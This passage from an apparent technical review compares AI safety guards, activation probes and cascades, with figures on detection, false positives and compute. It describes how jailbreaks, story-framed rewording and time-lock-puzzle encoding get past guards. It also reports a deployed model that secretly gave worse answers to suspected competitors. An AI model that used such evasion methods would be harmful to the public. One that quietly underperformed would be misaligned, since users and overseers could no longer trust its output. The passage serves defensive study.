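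StreamGuard did slightly better than the streaming Qwen3Guard on the same 813 replies. At 8B, it flagged 92.6% of them by the end of the marked sentence and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard. But all the replies in this test are unsafe, and in 91% of them the marked sentence is the first. A guard that flagged every reply immediately would get a perfect score, so the results mean little without a false-positive rate from another test. On harmless replies to XSTest prompts, the two guards had nearly equal false-positive rates, at 4.5% and 4.6%.

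Yu and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same datasets. The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets they did not build. A false positive here means the guard flagged a harmless reply at any point.

| Guard | Harmful replies flagged within two chunks | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (4B) | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 84.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, standard | 84.3% | 11.8% |
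| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 65.0% | 7.7% |

The standard Qwen3Guard caught more harm early than the streaming version but interrupted more harmless replies. On a fifth dataset, which Yu and colleagues built from replies with written reasoning, the streaming version flagged 13% of the harmless replies, compared with 45% for the standard version and 59% for Llama Guard 3. SentGuard did best on that dataset, but it had been trained on similar examples.

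Adding partial replies to SentGuard's training raised early detection on one dataset from 61% to 89%. Yu and colleagues don't give the false-positive rate without the extra training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better separation of harmful replies from safe ones and how much from a lower threshold for flagging. They argue that a change of threshold can't be the whole explanation because detection also improved later in the replies, but a lower threshold would raise detection at every point.

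Stopping harmful answers early can mean interrupting many harmless ones. ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way through, and withheld 88% of the harmful text. At the same threshold, which Na chose for early interception, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, a rate few services could accept.

### Second opinions and second attempts

Some false alarms occur because the words that would make a phrase harmless haven't been written yet. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that stops at the word "overdose" in a reply about preventing overdoses. The paper also reports tests of guards with GPT-4o on harmless requests that look harmful. The smallest streaming Qwen3Guard, with 0.6B parameters, caused 28% of these requests to be refused, compared with 17% for the standard version of the same size. The 8B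 streaming version reduced this to 11%, so a larger guard can more than make up for the missing context.

FreoStream adds a second check to the 0.6B guard. When the guard flags a token, a copy with extra trained weights predicts the rest of the reply, reasons about the whole reply and classifies it. The system stops the reply only if both checks return "unsafe". The rate of wrongful refusals was 7% with the second check and 29% without it. However, the protected model keeps writing during the second check. If the check took one second, a model writing 50 tokens a second could send the user another 50 tokens unless the system held them back.

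A system can also retry a flagged reply instead of ending it. Alibaba's researchers combined the 4B streaming guard with CARE, a method that holds back the latest 40 tokens. After a flag, the system deletes the unsafe text and has the protected model reconsider and try again, up to five times. On a test set of mostly harmful requests, the share of a small Qwen model's replies that another model rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

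## Can the protected model do most of the checking itself?

A guard model uses most of its computation to read text that the protected model has already read. An activation probe avoids this by classifying the activations that the protected model produces anyway. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google each published a design in which a probe screens everything and a language model examines only the suspicious cases. The two companies arrived at this design independently, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Anthropic developed its design in several steps and published how much computation each one required.

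### Two guards trained from written rules

Anthropic's first system, from January 2025, used one guard to check inputs and another to check outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, designed both specifically to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted topics. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and restricts acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and replies on each topic, and the researchers multiplied these examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them.

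The input guard outputs its verdict as a single token, as Llama Guard does. After every token of the reply, the output guard estimates how likely the finished reply is to be harmful, so it can stop the reply partway through.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. The first was a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product. The second version, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained to detect only chemical-weapons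 content, refused far less, but the researchers tested it only with automated attacks.

Anthropic's best-known figures come from the second version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone refused 14% of disguised requests of kinds absent from the guards' training data, and with the guards the system refused over 95%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as a drop in successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The guards therefore stopped about 95% of the attempts that the model would have answered (81.6 / 86). Ordinary benchmarks don't measure a guard's recall on requests the model would answer, so this is unusually direct evidence that guards can add a lot to a model that already refuses some requests. However, the test covered only ten questions on one subject.

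In a sample of prompts that people had used against the prototype, the input guard provided most of the protection. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with the input guard added and 0.5% with both guards. In about 1.2% of the automated attempts on the second version, the output guard acted too late, and the user would have received harmful text before the flag. A software error in the prototype also sent attackers up to 128 more tokens after the output guard had flagged the reply.

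The second version's guards raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, which Sharma and colleagues calculated from Anthropic's prices per token rather than by measuring computation directly. The average input had 19,323 tokens and the average reply 607, so 97% of what the guards read was input. On a service with short requests and long replies, the guards would add a smaller percentage to the cost, because a token costs more for the protected model to write than for a guard to read.

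### From two guards to a cascade

A request and a reply that each look harmless can be dangerous together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that exploited this, and replaced the separate input and output guards with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request first, then reads the reply in context as the protected model writes it. The old input guard worked well in this role without new training. But checking took 50% more compute, because a model the size of Haiku now read the replies instead of a smaller one.

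To reduce the cost, the researchers built a cascade. A cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a better classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. A false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so its threshold can be low. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e, then:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

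The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic to it. With the second stage's compute, c₂, set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, partly because newer models and better serving software had cut the second stage's compute to a third.

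Most of the remaining compute went to screening conversations that never needed a second check, so the next step was to find a first stage that used almost no compute.

### A probe as the first stage

For each token t, every layer of the protected model produces a list of activations. Anthropic's probe joins the lists from all the layers into one long list, ψ, and computes:

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

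W contains one learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number inside the brackets is the probe's score.

A probe on a model with L layers and d activations per layer needs 2 × L × d operations per token, because each activation needs one multiplication and one addition. For Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues use L = 46 and d = 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations. A separate 4B guard model needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

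Like other streaming checks, the probe has to judge unfinished text although its training labels describe whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to address this. They averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not cause a flag. They also gave each position in the text a weight during training, where z is the averaged score at that position:

weight = e^z / (sum of e^z over all positions)

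A position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange low with little penalty, as long as it scores some later passage high. In a harmless exchange, most of the penalty falls on the highest-scoring passage, where a false alarm would occur.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the low-compute classifier from the earlier cascade and nearly as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

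In the final system, the probe also contributes to the second stage's verdict. When it escalates an exchange, the system combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, so a confident classifier can overrule the probe.

Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the real service. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 550 and the system marked about five for refusal. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute is about 0.055 on the scale used above, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues also report an eightfold reduction.

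### Making sense of Anthropic's figures

The table compares Anthropic's four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Cost of checking (separate guards = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Queries by attackers | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
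| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence that each system was safer than the last. Even if the final system had been as weak as the separate guards, there would have been about a 12% chance of attackers finding no more than one serious weakness in 198,000 queries. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems. The evidence for reading both sides of the exchange is stronger. The three systems that do so had a total of eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate guards.

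The table gives a refusal rate of 0.073% for the separate guards, whereas the 2025 paper reported an increase of 0.38 points, because the two figures are for different versions of the first system. The 2025 version covered only chemical weapons, and its thresholds could raise the refusal rate on WildChat conversations with several turns by up to 0.5 points. The version in the table covers all four kinds of weapon, has a smaller output guard, and refuses only 0.1% of WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the newer version's less sensitive thresholds are the most likely reason. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because the 2025 paper's 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations would be very surprising at a true rate of 0.073%.

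Anthropic claims that the new system reduced refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. From a baseline of 0.073%, the reduction is about 32%. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, so adding the probe saved computation but did not reduce refusals.

Even so, 0.05% is very low. That figure includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate can hardly be higher. The general-purpose guards in IBM's benchmark flagged 1.5% to 3.6% of harmless prompts. But Anthropic's system screens for only one group of subjects, which rarely come up in ordinary conversation. Keeping the false-positive rate this low would be much harder with a guard that also had to detect harassment or fraud.

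The compute figures are easier to reconcile. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the separate guards' compute, not the protected model's. If the separate guards add 23.7% to the model's compute, the new system adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic estimates roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. An exact match would be surprising, because the 23.7% comes from the 2025 version of the guards and a different protected model.

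### Google's probes and very long prompts

Anthropic's tests mostly avoided the problem of very long prompts, because they cut off the text at 20,000 tokens when evaluating probes. Google's Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests buried in huge amounts of code. Training a probe on such long prompts took 22 times as many resources as training it on short ones, so they looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Their probes read only the request.

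The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each in a prompt where 100,000 harmless tokens score −1. The average is still almost exactly −1, so the probe passes the prompt. The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for most of their experiments instead averages each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

score = highest value, over all runs of ten tokens, of (Σ αv / Σ α)

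Here v is a token's score and α is a learned weight that lets some tokens count more than others. In the example, the harmful run scores 5 however long the prompt is.

These are the results for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a written instruction to classify each prompt:

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
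|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring run of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The probe that relied on single tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. Using runs of ten tokens avoided most false alarms and most missed attacks.

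Flash still had the lowest overall error, at 2.04% compared with 2.64% for the ten-token probe, on a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. (The paper describes one probe as better than all the language models, but its results table doesn't support this.) The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, twice as many as Flash. Its advantage is that it cost over 10,000 times less.

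Kramár and colleagues then combined the two in a cascade that accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high and sends the rest of the prompts to Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and used Flash for fewer than 10% of prompts. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy. In Anthropic's cascade, even a very high probe score only leads to a second check, so the probe alone can't trigger a refusal.

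The researchers also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by repeatedly rewriting them with a language model. The best design had about the same error as the ten-token probe. Google has since drawn on this work to add probes that detect cyberattacks to the live Gemini service.

### What a probe costs on a real server

A probe adds very few operations, but a busy server also has to collect the activations and report the scores without interrupting its other work. *PGuard*, from Alibaba, describes a probe built into SGLang, a program for running language models. If the software waits for a score at the wrong moment, it can hold up every conversation in the current batch, which wastes far more time than calculating the score. With careful scheduling, PGuard added 0.82% to 2.26% to the running time of a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters.

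PGuard reads several of the protected model's layers and weights each layer separately for every token. Its simplest version scores each token on its own. Slower versions keep a running summary of earlier tokens, which made them better at classifying replies. An operator can set a different threshold for each category of harm, save computation by scoring only once every few tokens, or send flagged text to an external guard.

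On text requests to a 9B Qwen model, PGuard had an average F1 of 0.836, close to the score of the separate Qwen3Guard. On requests that included images, it scored 0.741, compared with 0.474 for Llama Guard 4. PGuard was trained to detect a broad range of harms, so its results suggest probes can be useful beyond weapons and cyberattacks.

A business that rents a model through an online interface can't read the model's activations, so it has to rely on the provider's probe or run a separate guard. Each probe is also trained for one particular model, so an operator who switches models has to train a new probe.

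### Training a probe on the model's replies

A probe can also learn to predict whether the protected model will answer harmfully, instead of whether the request is harmful. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) trained a classifier called OutGuard to do this, using examples of how the protected model responded.

The OutGuard paper sorts exchanges with models that handle text and images into four groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, harmful requests that it answered with a warning or advice against the plan, and harmful requests that it answered harmfully. Only the last group counts as unsafe. At every layer, the activations for harmless requests were clearly separate from those for the other three groups, so recognising a harmful request is fairly easy. OutGuard has the harder task of recognising when the model is answering one harmfully.

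To build OutGuard, Li and Zhan trained one classifier for each layer of the model. Each classifier learns which tokens of the reply matter most, and those that do well on a validation set vote on the verdict. Li and Zhan report that OutGuard matched existing methods on safety and greatly reduced over-refusal.

OutGuard is described as classifying a reply before the model has finished producing it. But it is trained on activations from the reply's tokens, so it needs at least part of the reply first. It also learns from the current model's successes and failures, so later changes to that model's refusal training could make its labels out of date.

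### Do probes and guards miss the same requests?

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of external classifiers did. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the probe was apparently using information in the activations that the external classifiers did not get from the text. Karne, by contrast, found that probes and guards both do much worse on the softly worded requests that the protected model answers.

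The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **Domain.** Anthropic tested only questions about weapons, while Karne tested eight categories of harm. Questions about weapons may contain technical terms that give them away even when the wording is mild.
- **Training data.** Anthropic's training data included many disguised requests, and a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the examples. One of Karne's three activation classifiers used only 200 prompts.
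- **Text.** Anthropic's probe reads the request and the reply, while Karne's monitors read only the request.

Google's results help to separate these explanations because its probes also cover a narrow subject and were trained on expert-labelled examples, but read only the request. On plainly worded short attacks, the ten-token probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6%. Another model then rewrote such attacks as parts of stories, and an automated grader checked that they still drew harmful answers. Flash missed 20.7% of these and the probe missed 42.5%, so a narrow subject and expert labels did not remove the weakness that Karne describes.

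This makes the third difference the most likely explanation. If softer wording keeps the protected model from representing a request as harmful, a probe that reads only the request has little to detect. Once the model starts writing a harmful answer, the activations also reflect the answer. The probe's design also matters. A version that used the highest-scoring tokens instead of the highest-scoring run missed only 23.0% of the rewritten attacks, though it flagged more harmless long prompts (1.9% instead of 1.2%).

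The two findings are compatible, because two classifiers can both miss most softly worded requests and still differ on which ones they miss, as some of Karne's pairs did. Combining a probe with an external classifier helped Anthropic because the probe was nearly as good as the classifier. The gain may be slightly exaggerated, since Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it. None of these experiments tested a reply-reading probe on softly worded requests about many kinds of harm, the case that matters most to an operator of a general chatbot.

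### Asking the model for its own verdict

An operator can also ask the protected model directly whether a conversation is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that a leading language model, simply instructed to monitor requests, did much better than the supervision systems on the market. But models often answered requests that they had flagged as harmful, so their refusals can understate how well they recognise harm.

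In Google's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the protected model and one of the classifiers. It judged requests slightly more accurately than the ten-token probe, but Kramár and colleagues warn that checking everything with a model as capable as the protected one could double the cost.

The model could also judge the whole conversation after it has replied. That would be too late to stop the reply, but it could help an operator find accounts that repeatedly ask for harmful help, or conversations that a person should review. A false positive would do less damage here, because it would only add a conversation to a list for further checks.

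### Sending flagged requests to an older model

Anthropic handled flagged requests differently for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, when the safeguards flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the system sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. A biologist with a harmless question would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Rerouting makes each false positive less disruptive, so the operator can use a more sensitive threshold. Rerouting protects the public only if the older model refuses dangerous requests or can't help much with them.

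Fable 5 also had a safeguard that deliberately gave worse answers, without telling users, to anyone who appeared to be developing a competing AI model. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a technical document about its abilities and risks. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that the company's blog post about the model left it out. The system card says Anthropic was worried about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development" but was unsure how severe the risk was.

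The secrecy made false positives harder to correct. Users who got a poor answer could not tell whether a false positive or an ordinary model mistake had caused it, so they had no clear error to report. However, a visible flag shows people trying to avoid the safeguard which requests trigger it.

After the complaints, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible and to send these requests to Opus 4.8 too. Leodex reports that the change will increase false positives and that Anthropic gave no timeline for reducing them.

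## Which defence holds up against unfamiliar attacks and changes to the weights?

Attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them, so a defence has to cope with attacks its developers did not train it on. If a model's weights are open, anyone can also retrain the model or run it without a guard.

### Guard models on new prompts

A guard model's score on a public benchmark poorly predicts how it will handle unfamiliar attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. Just over half of the new prompts present a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

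In Young's results, every guard was less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. But about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything has lower accuracy on the new set even if it is no worse at recognising harm. To correct for this, the last two columns give recall on the harmful prompts alone, calculated from the published accuracies. Some figures are ranges because Young doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard allowed.

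| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

The three guards with the best public scores really were much worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard caught nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones. Llama Guard 3's accuracy also fell by 26 points, but its recall was low on both sets, so nearly all of that fall comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

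Young suggests that the guards may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on the same prompts, but can't rule out that the new prompts are a different kind of text. Some of the new prompts are also hard to label. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), a question many operators would want a chatbot to answer.

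Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop in accuracy, which Young treats as the best generalisation. But it flagged only half of the harmful prompts. It passed 12.5% as safe, which implies that it gave no verdict Young's software could read on the other 38% or so. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt like an ordinary chatbot, sometimes with harmful content. Users don't normally see a guard's output, so the harm depends on how the surrounding software handles it. If the software had counted every unreadable answer as a flag, this guard would have blocked about 87% of the harmful prompts and 34% of the harmless ones.

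### Attacks on a guarded model

Young tested the guards alone. Wang and colleagues placed them around Llama 3 8B and measured how often nine kinds of attack drew a harmful answer from the whole system. Without a guard, the average was 23.7%. These are the averages for three of the guards they tested:

| Guard | As an input check | As an output check |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard | 22.7% | 22.5% |
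| WildGuard | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 14.1% |

When used to check inputs, the original Llama Guard flagged about 30% of the attacks but lowered their success rate by only one percentage point, because Llama 3 would have refused most of the flagged attacks anyway. Karne later found the same problem with newer guards.

The guards' effectiveness also varied widely by attack, which the averages don't show. One attack, which adapts to the model's replies over several turns of conversation, succeeded 91% of the time without a guard and between 91% and 96% of the time with any of the three guards. On the other eight attacks, GuardReasoner's input check cut the average success rate from 15.2% to 3.7%.

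Wang and colleagues also measured delay and false positives. Most guards added about half a second or less, but GuardReasoner was among the slowest and used the most memory. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts when it checked inputs and fewer than 5% when it checked outputs. It gave nearly the same protection either way, so checking outputs was the better choice for this guard, except that the wait was longer.

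The researchers ranked the guards by averaging five equally weighted measures: attack success, attacks missed by the guard, delay, memory and false positives. Prompt Guard, a Meta classifier with only 86 million parameters, came first even though about 60% of attacks got past it. GuardReasoner's input check had the lowest attack success rate but came last. An operator with plenty of hardware and a serious misuse problem would rank the guards in almost the reverse order.

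### Four commercial systems under the same attacks

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four commercial systems through their online interfaces, with all their usual defences in place. The researchers combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 fixed attacks, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. They called an attack universal if it drew a detailed harmful answer to at least 75% of the requests in a field. To limit the expense, they tried each attack on a few requests first and dropped the attacks that did badly.

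| System | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs of $278 and $58 are the total spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal ones. Timm and colleagues also estimated that finding and confirming one universal attack in a given field would cost an attacker $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These ranges leave out biology, where no random attack was universal on any of the four systems. FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore wrongly describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every field.

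The results for Claude and GPT are strong but limited. Even with no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for Gemini and 6.3% for Grok. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the system's responses, which human attackers used during thousands of hours of attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

Testing the models without attacks would not have revealed this ranking. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any attack, Claude gave a harmful answer to none of them, GPT and Gemini to one each, and Grok to 15. Gemini did as well as GPT on this test but failed against hundreds of attacks.

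### Which layers did the four systems have?

The companies disclose different amounts about their defences:

- **Claude Fable 5.** Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes small separate classifiers that detect restricted biology requests and harmful output. By then, the system was sending flagged requests to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about biology.
- **GPT-5.6 Sol.** OpenAI lists safety training and newly added activation classifiers for sensitive subjects. The service also has filters that block hazardous biology requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.
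- **Grok 4.5.** For an earlier version, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes safety training and an input filter for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.
- **Gemini 3.1 Pro.** Google has disclosed the least. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which covers earlier models, notes that Google DeepMind used classifiers but published almost nothing about them.

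Timm and colleagues recorded how often each service rejected a plain harmful request before the model generated anything. The table shows the average rate across their two sets of requests.

| System | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
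| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Grok's pattern fits the chemical and biological filter that xAI described for the earlier version. Gemini's zero for cyber is surprising because Google had already added cyberattack probes to the live service, but those probes may do something other than reject requests outright.

### Can the test separate the guard from the model?

Timm and colleagues scored only the final result of each attack, so their results can't directly show which defence stopped a failed attack. An input check, a refusal or an output check could have stopped it.

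Random attacks were less often universal where the service rejected most plain requests before generation. In nine of the 20 combinations of system and field, the service rejected at least 80% of plain requests at this stage, and no random attack was universal. Random attacks were universal in eight of the other 11. The three exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol in the chemical, nuclear and explosives fields, where the service rejected few plain requests before generation.

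This pattern suggests that separate checks contribute a lot, but companies may also train their models hardest to refuse in the fields they screen. GPT's three exceptions could be due to better refusal training or activation classifiers that act later in the process.

The biology results are also less certain than the rest. When people checked the automated grader, it had missed a third of the successful biology attacks. At that rate, a perfect attack would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. But the grader also missed 27% of successful explosives attacks, and the test still found universal attacks there, so a high miss rate doesn't always hide them.

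A better experiment would repeat the attacks with the outer checks switched off. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its biology filters, but SecureBio used it to measure what the model could do in biology, not how well it resisted attacks. Systems can also refuse similar requests by different means. In the biology tasks in LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, nearly all of the newer Grok's refusals came from the model itself, while the other systems relied mostly on separate moderation.

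Another gap in FAR.AI's test is that it included no harmless requests, so a service that rejected every question about chemistry would have done perfectly in that field. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter safeguards inconvenience users with harmless requests. Its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

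### FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard

Timm and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for the same five fields. It requires that no known or easily found attack of the types they tested can reliably get usable help from a system. Developers can choose which defences they use to meet it.

They recommend several layers of defence: monitors for the model's reasoning and activations, separate input and output checks that consider the whole conversation, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. They also advise testing combinations of attacks, because attacks often work better together. They advise against relying on text filters alone, because a reworded or disguised request can often get past them.

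A system that fails the standard is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already block. Passing shows much less, because version 1.0 excludes adaptive attacks, which most guards failed to stop in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

### A theoretical limit on guards

However many attacks a guard has stopped, it may still miss the next one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no input check much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The theorem has four main conditions:

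- The guard can query the model during training, but it can't read the model's weights or activations when it checks a prompt.
- The guard runs significantly faster than the model.
- The guard must accept nearly all innocent prompts, and there must be a wide variety of these.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve, with no way to save time by splitting up the work.

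Cryptographers have not proved that such puzzles exist, but they have plausible candidates. In the best known, the creator picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, n. The solver has to calculate:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to start with r and square it t times in a row. The creator can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

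Suppose p is 7, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 10. The solver squares 2 ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time, and reaches 16. The creator divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. With huge primes and a very large t, the creator still finishes quickly while the solver needs a long time.

The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request:

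1. An attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts the request with the answer as the key. The result looks like a string of random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker supplies the encrypted bits instead, and the program writes a prompt that looks innocent.
3. The model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it.
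4. The guard doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one. If it flags 1% of innocent prompts, it will flag about 1% of these.

Ball and colleagues prove stronger versions for a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. In that case, even a guard with as much computing power as the model fails. They also prove a limit for output checks, but it applies only when the harm in a reply is very hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

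These are worst-case results. The theorem proves that a model of this kind can exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. An ordinary chatbot doesn't decode hidden bits and solve puzzles before it answers. The proof gives no miss rate for real models and real users, so even if it is correct, a guard could catch 99% of the harmful requests a service receives.

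The main theorem also doesn't cover several defences. An 8B guard in front of an 8B model is not much faster than the model it protects. An activation probe reads the model's internals, where the decrypted request might be visible. An output check can catch an openly harmful reply even if the prompt looked innocent.

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, which is a broader claim than the theorem proves. They argue for taking the result seriously because people have exploited seemingly theoretical flaws before. In 2016, for instance, thieves stole more than $60 million through one in Ethereum software. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a guard as a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't help an operator choose between two guards.

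### When anyone can download the model

The protection each defence offers depends on who controls the weights:

| Who runs the model | Guard model | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, as an online service | Users can't remove it, and the developer can update it | Users can't edit the weights |
| A business, from downloaded weights | Works if the business installs it | Present, but the business's own fine-tuning may weaken it |
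| Someone seeking harmful answers, from downloaded weights | Absent | Present until that person removes it |

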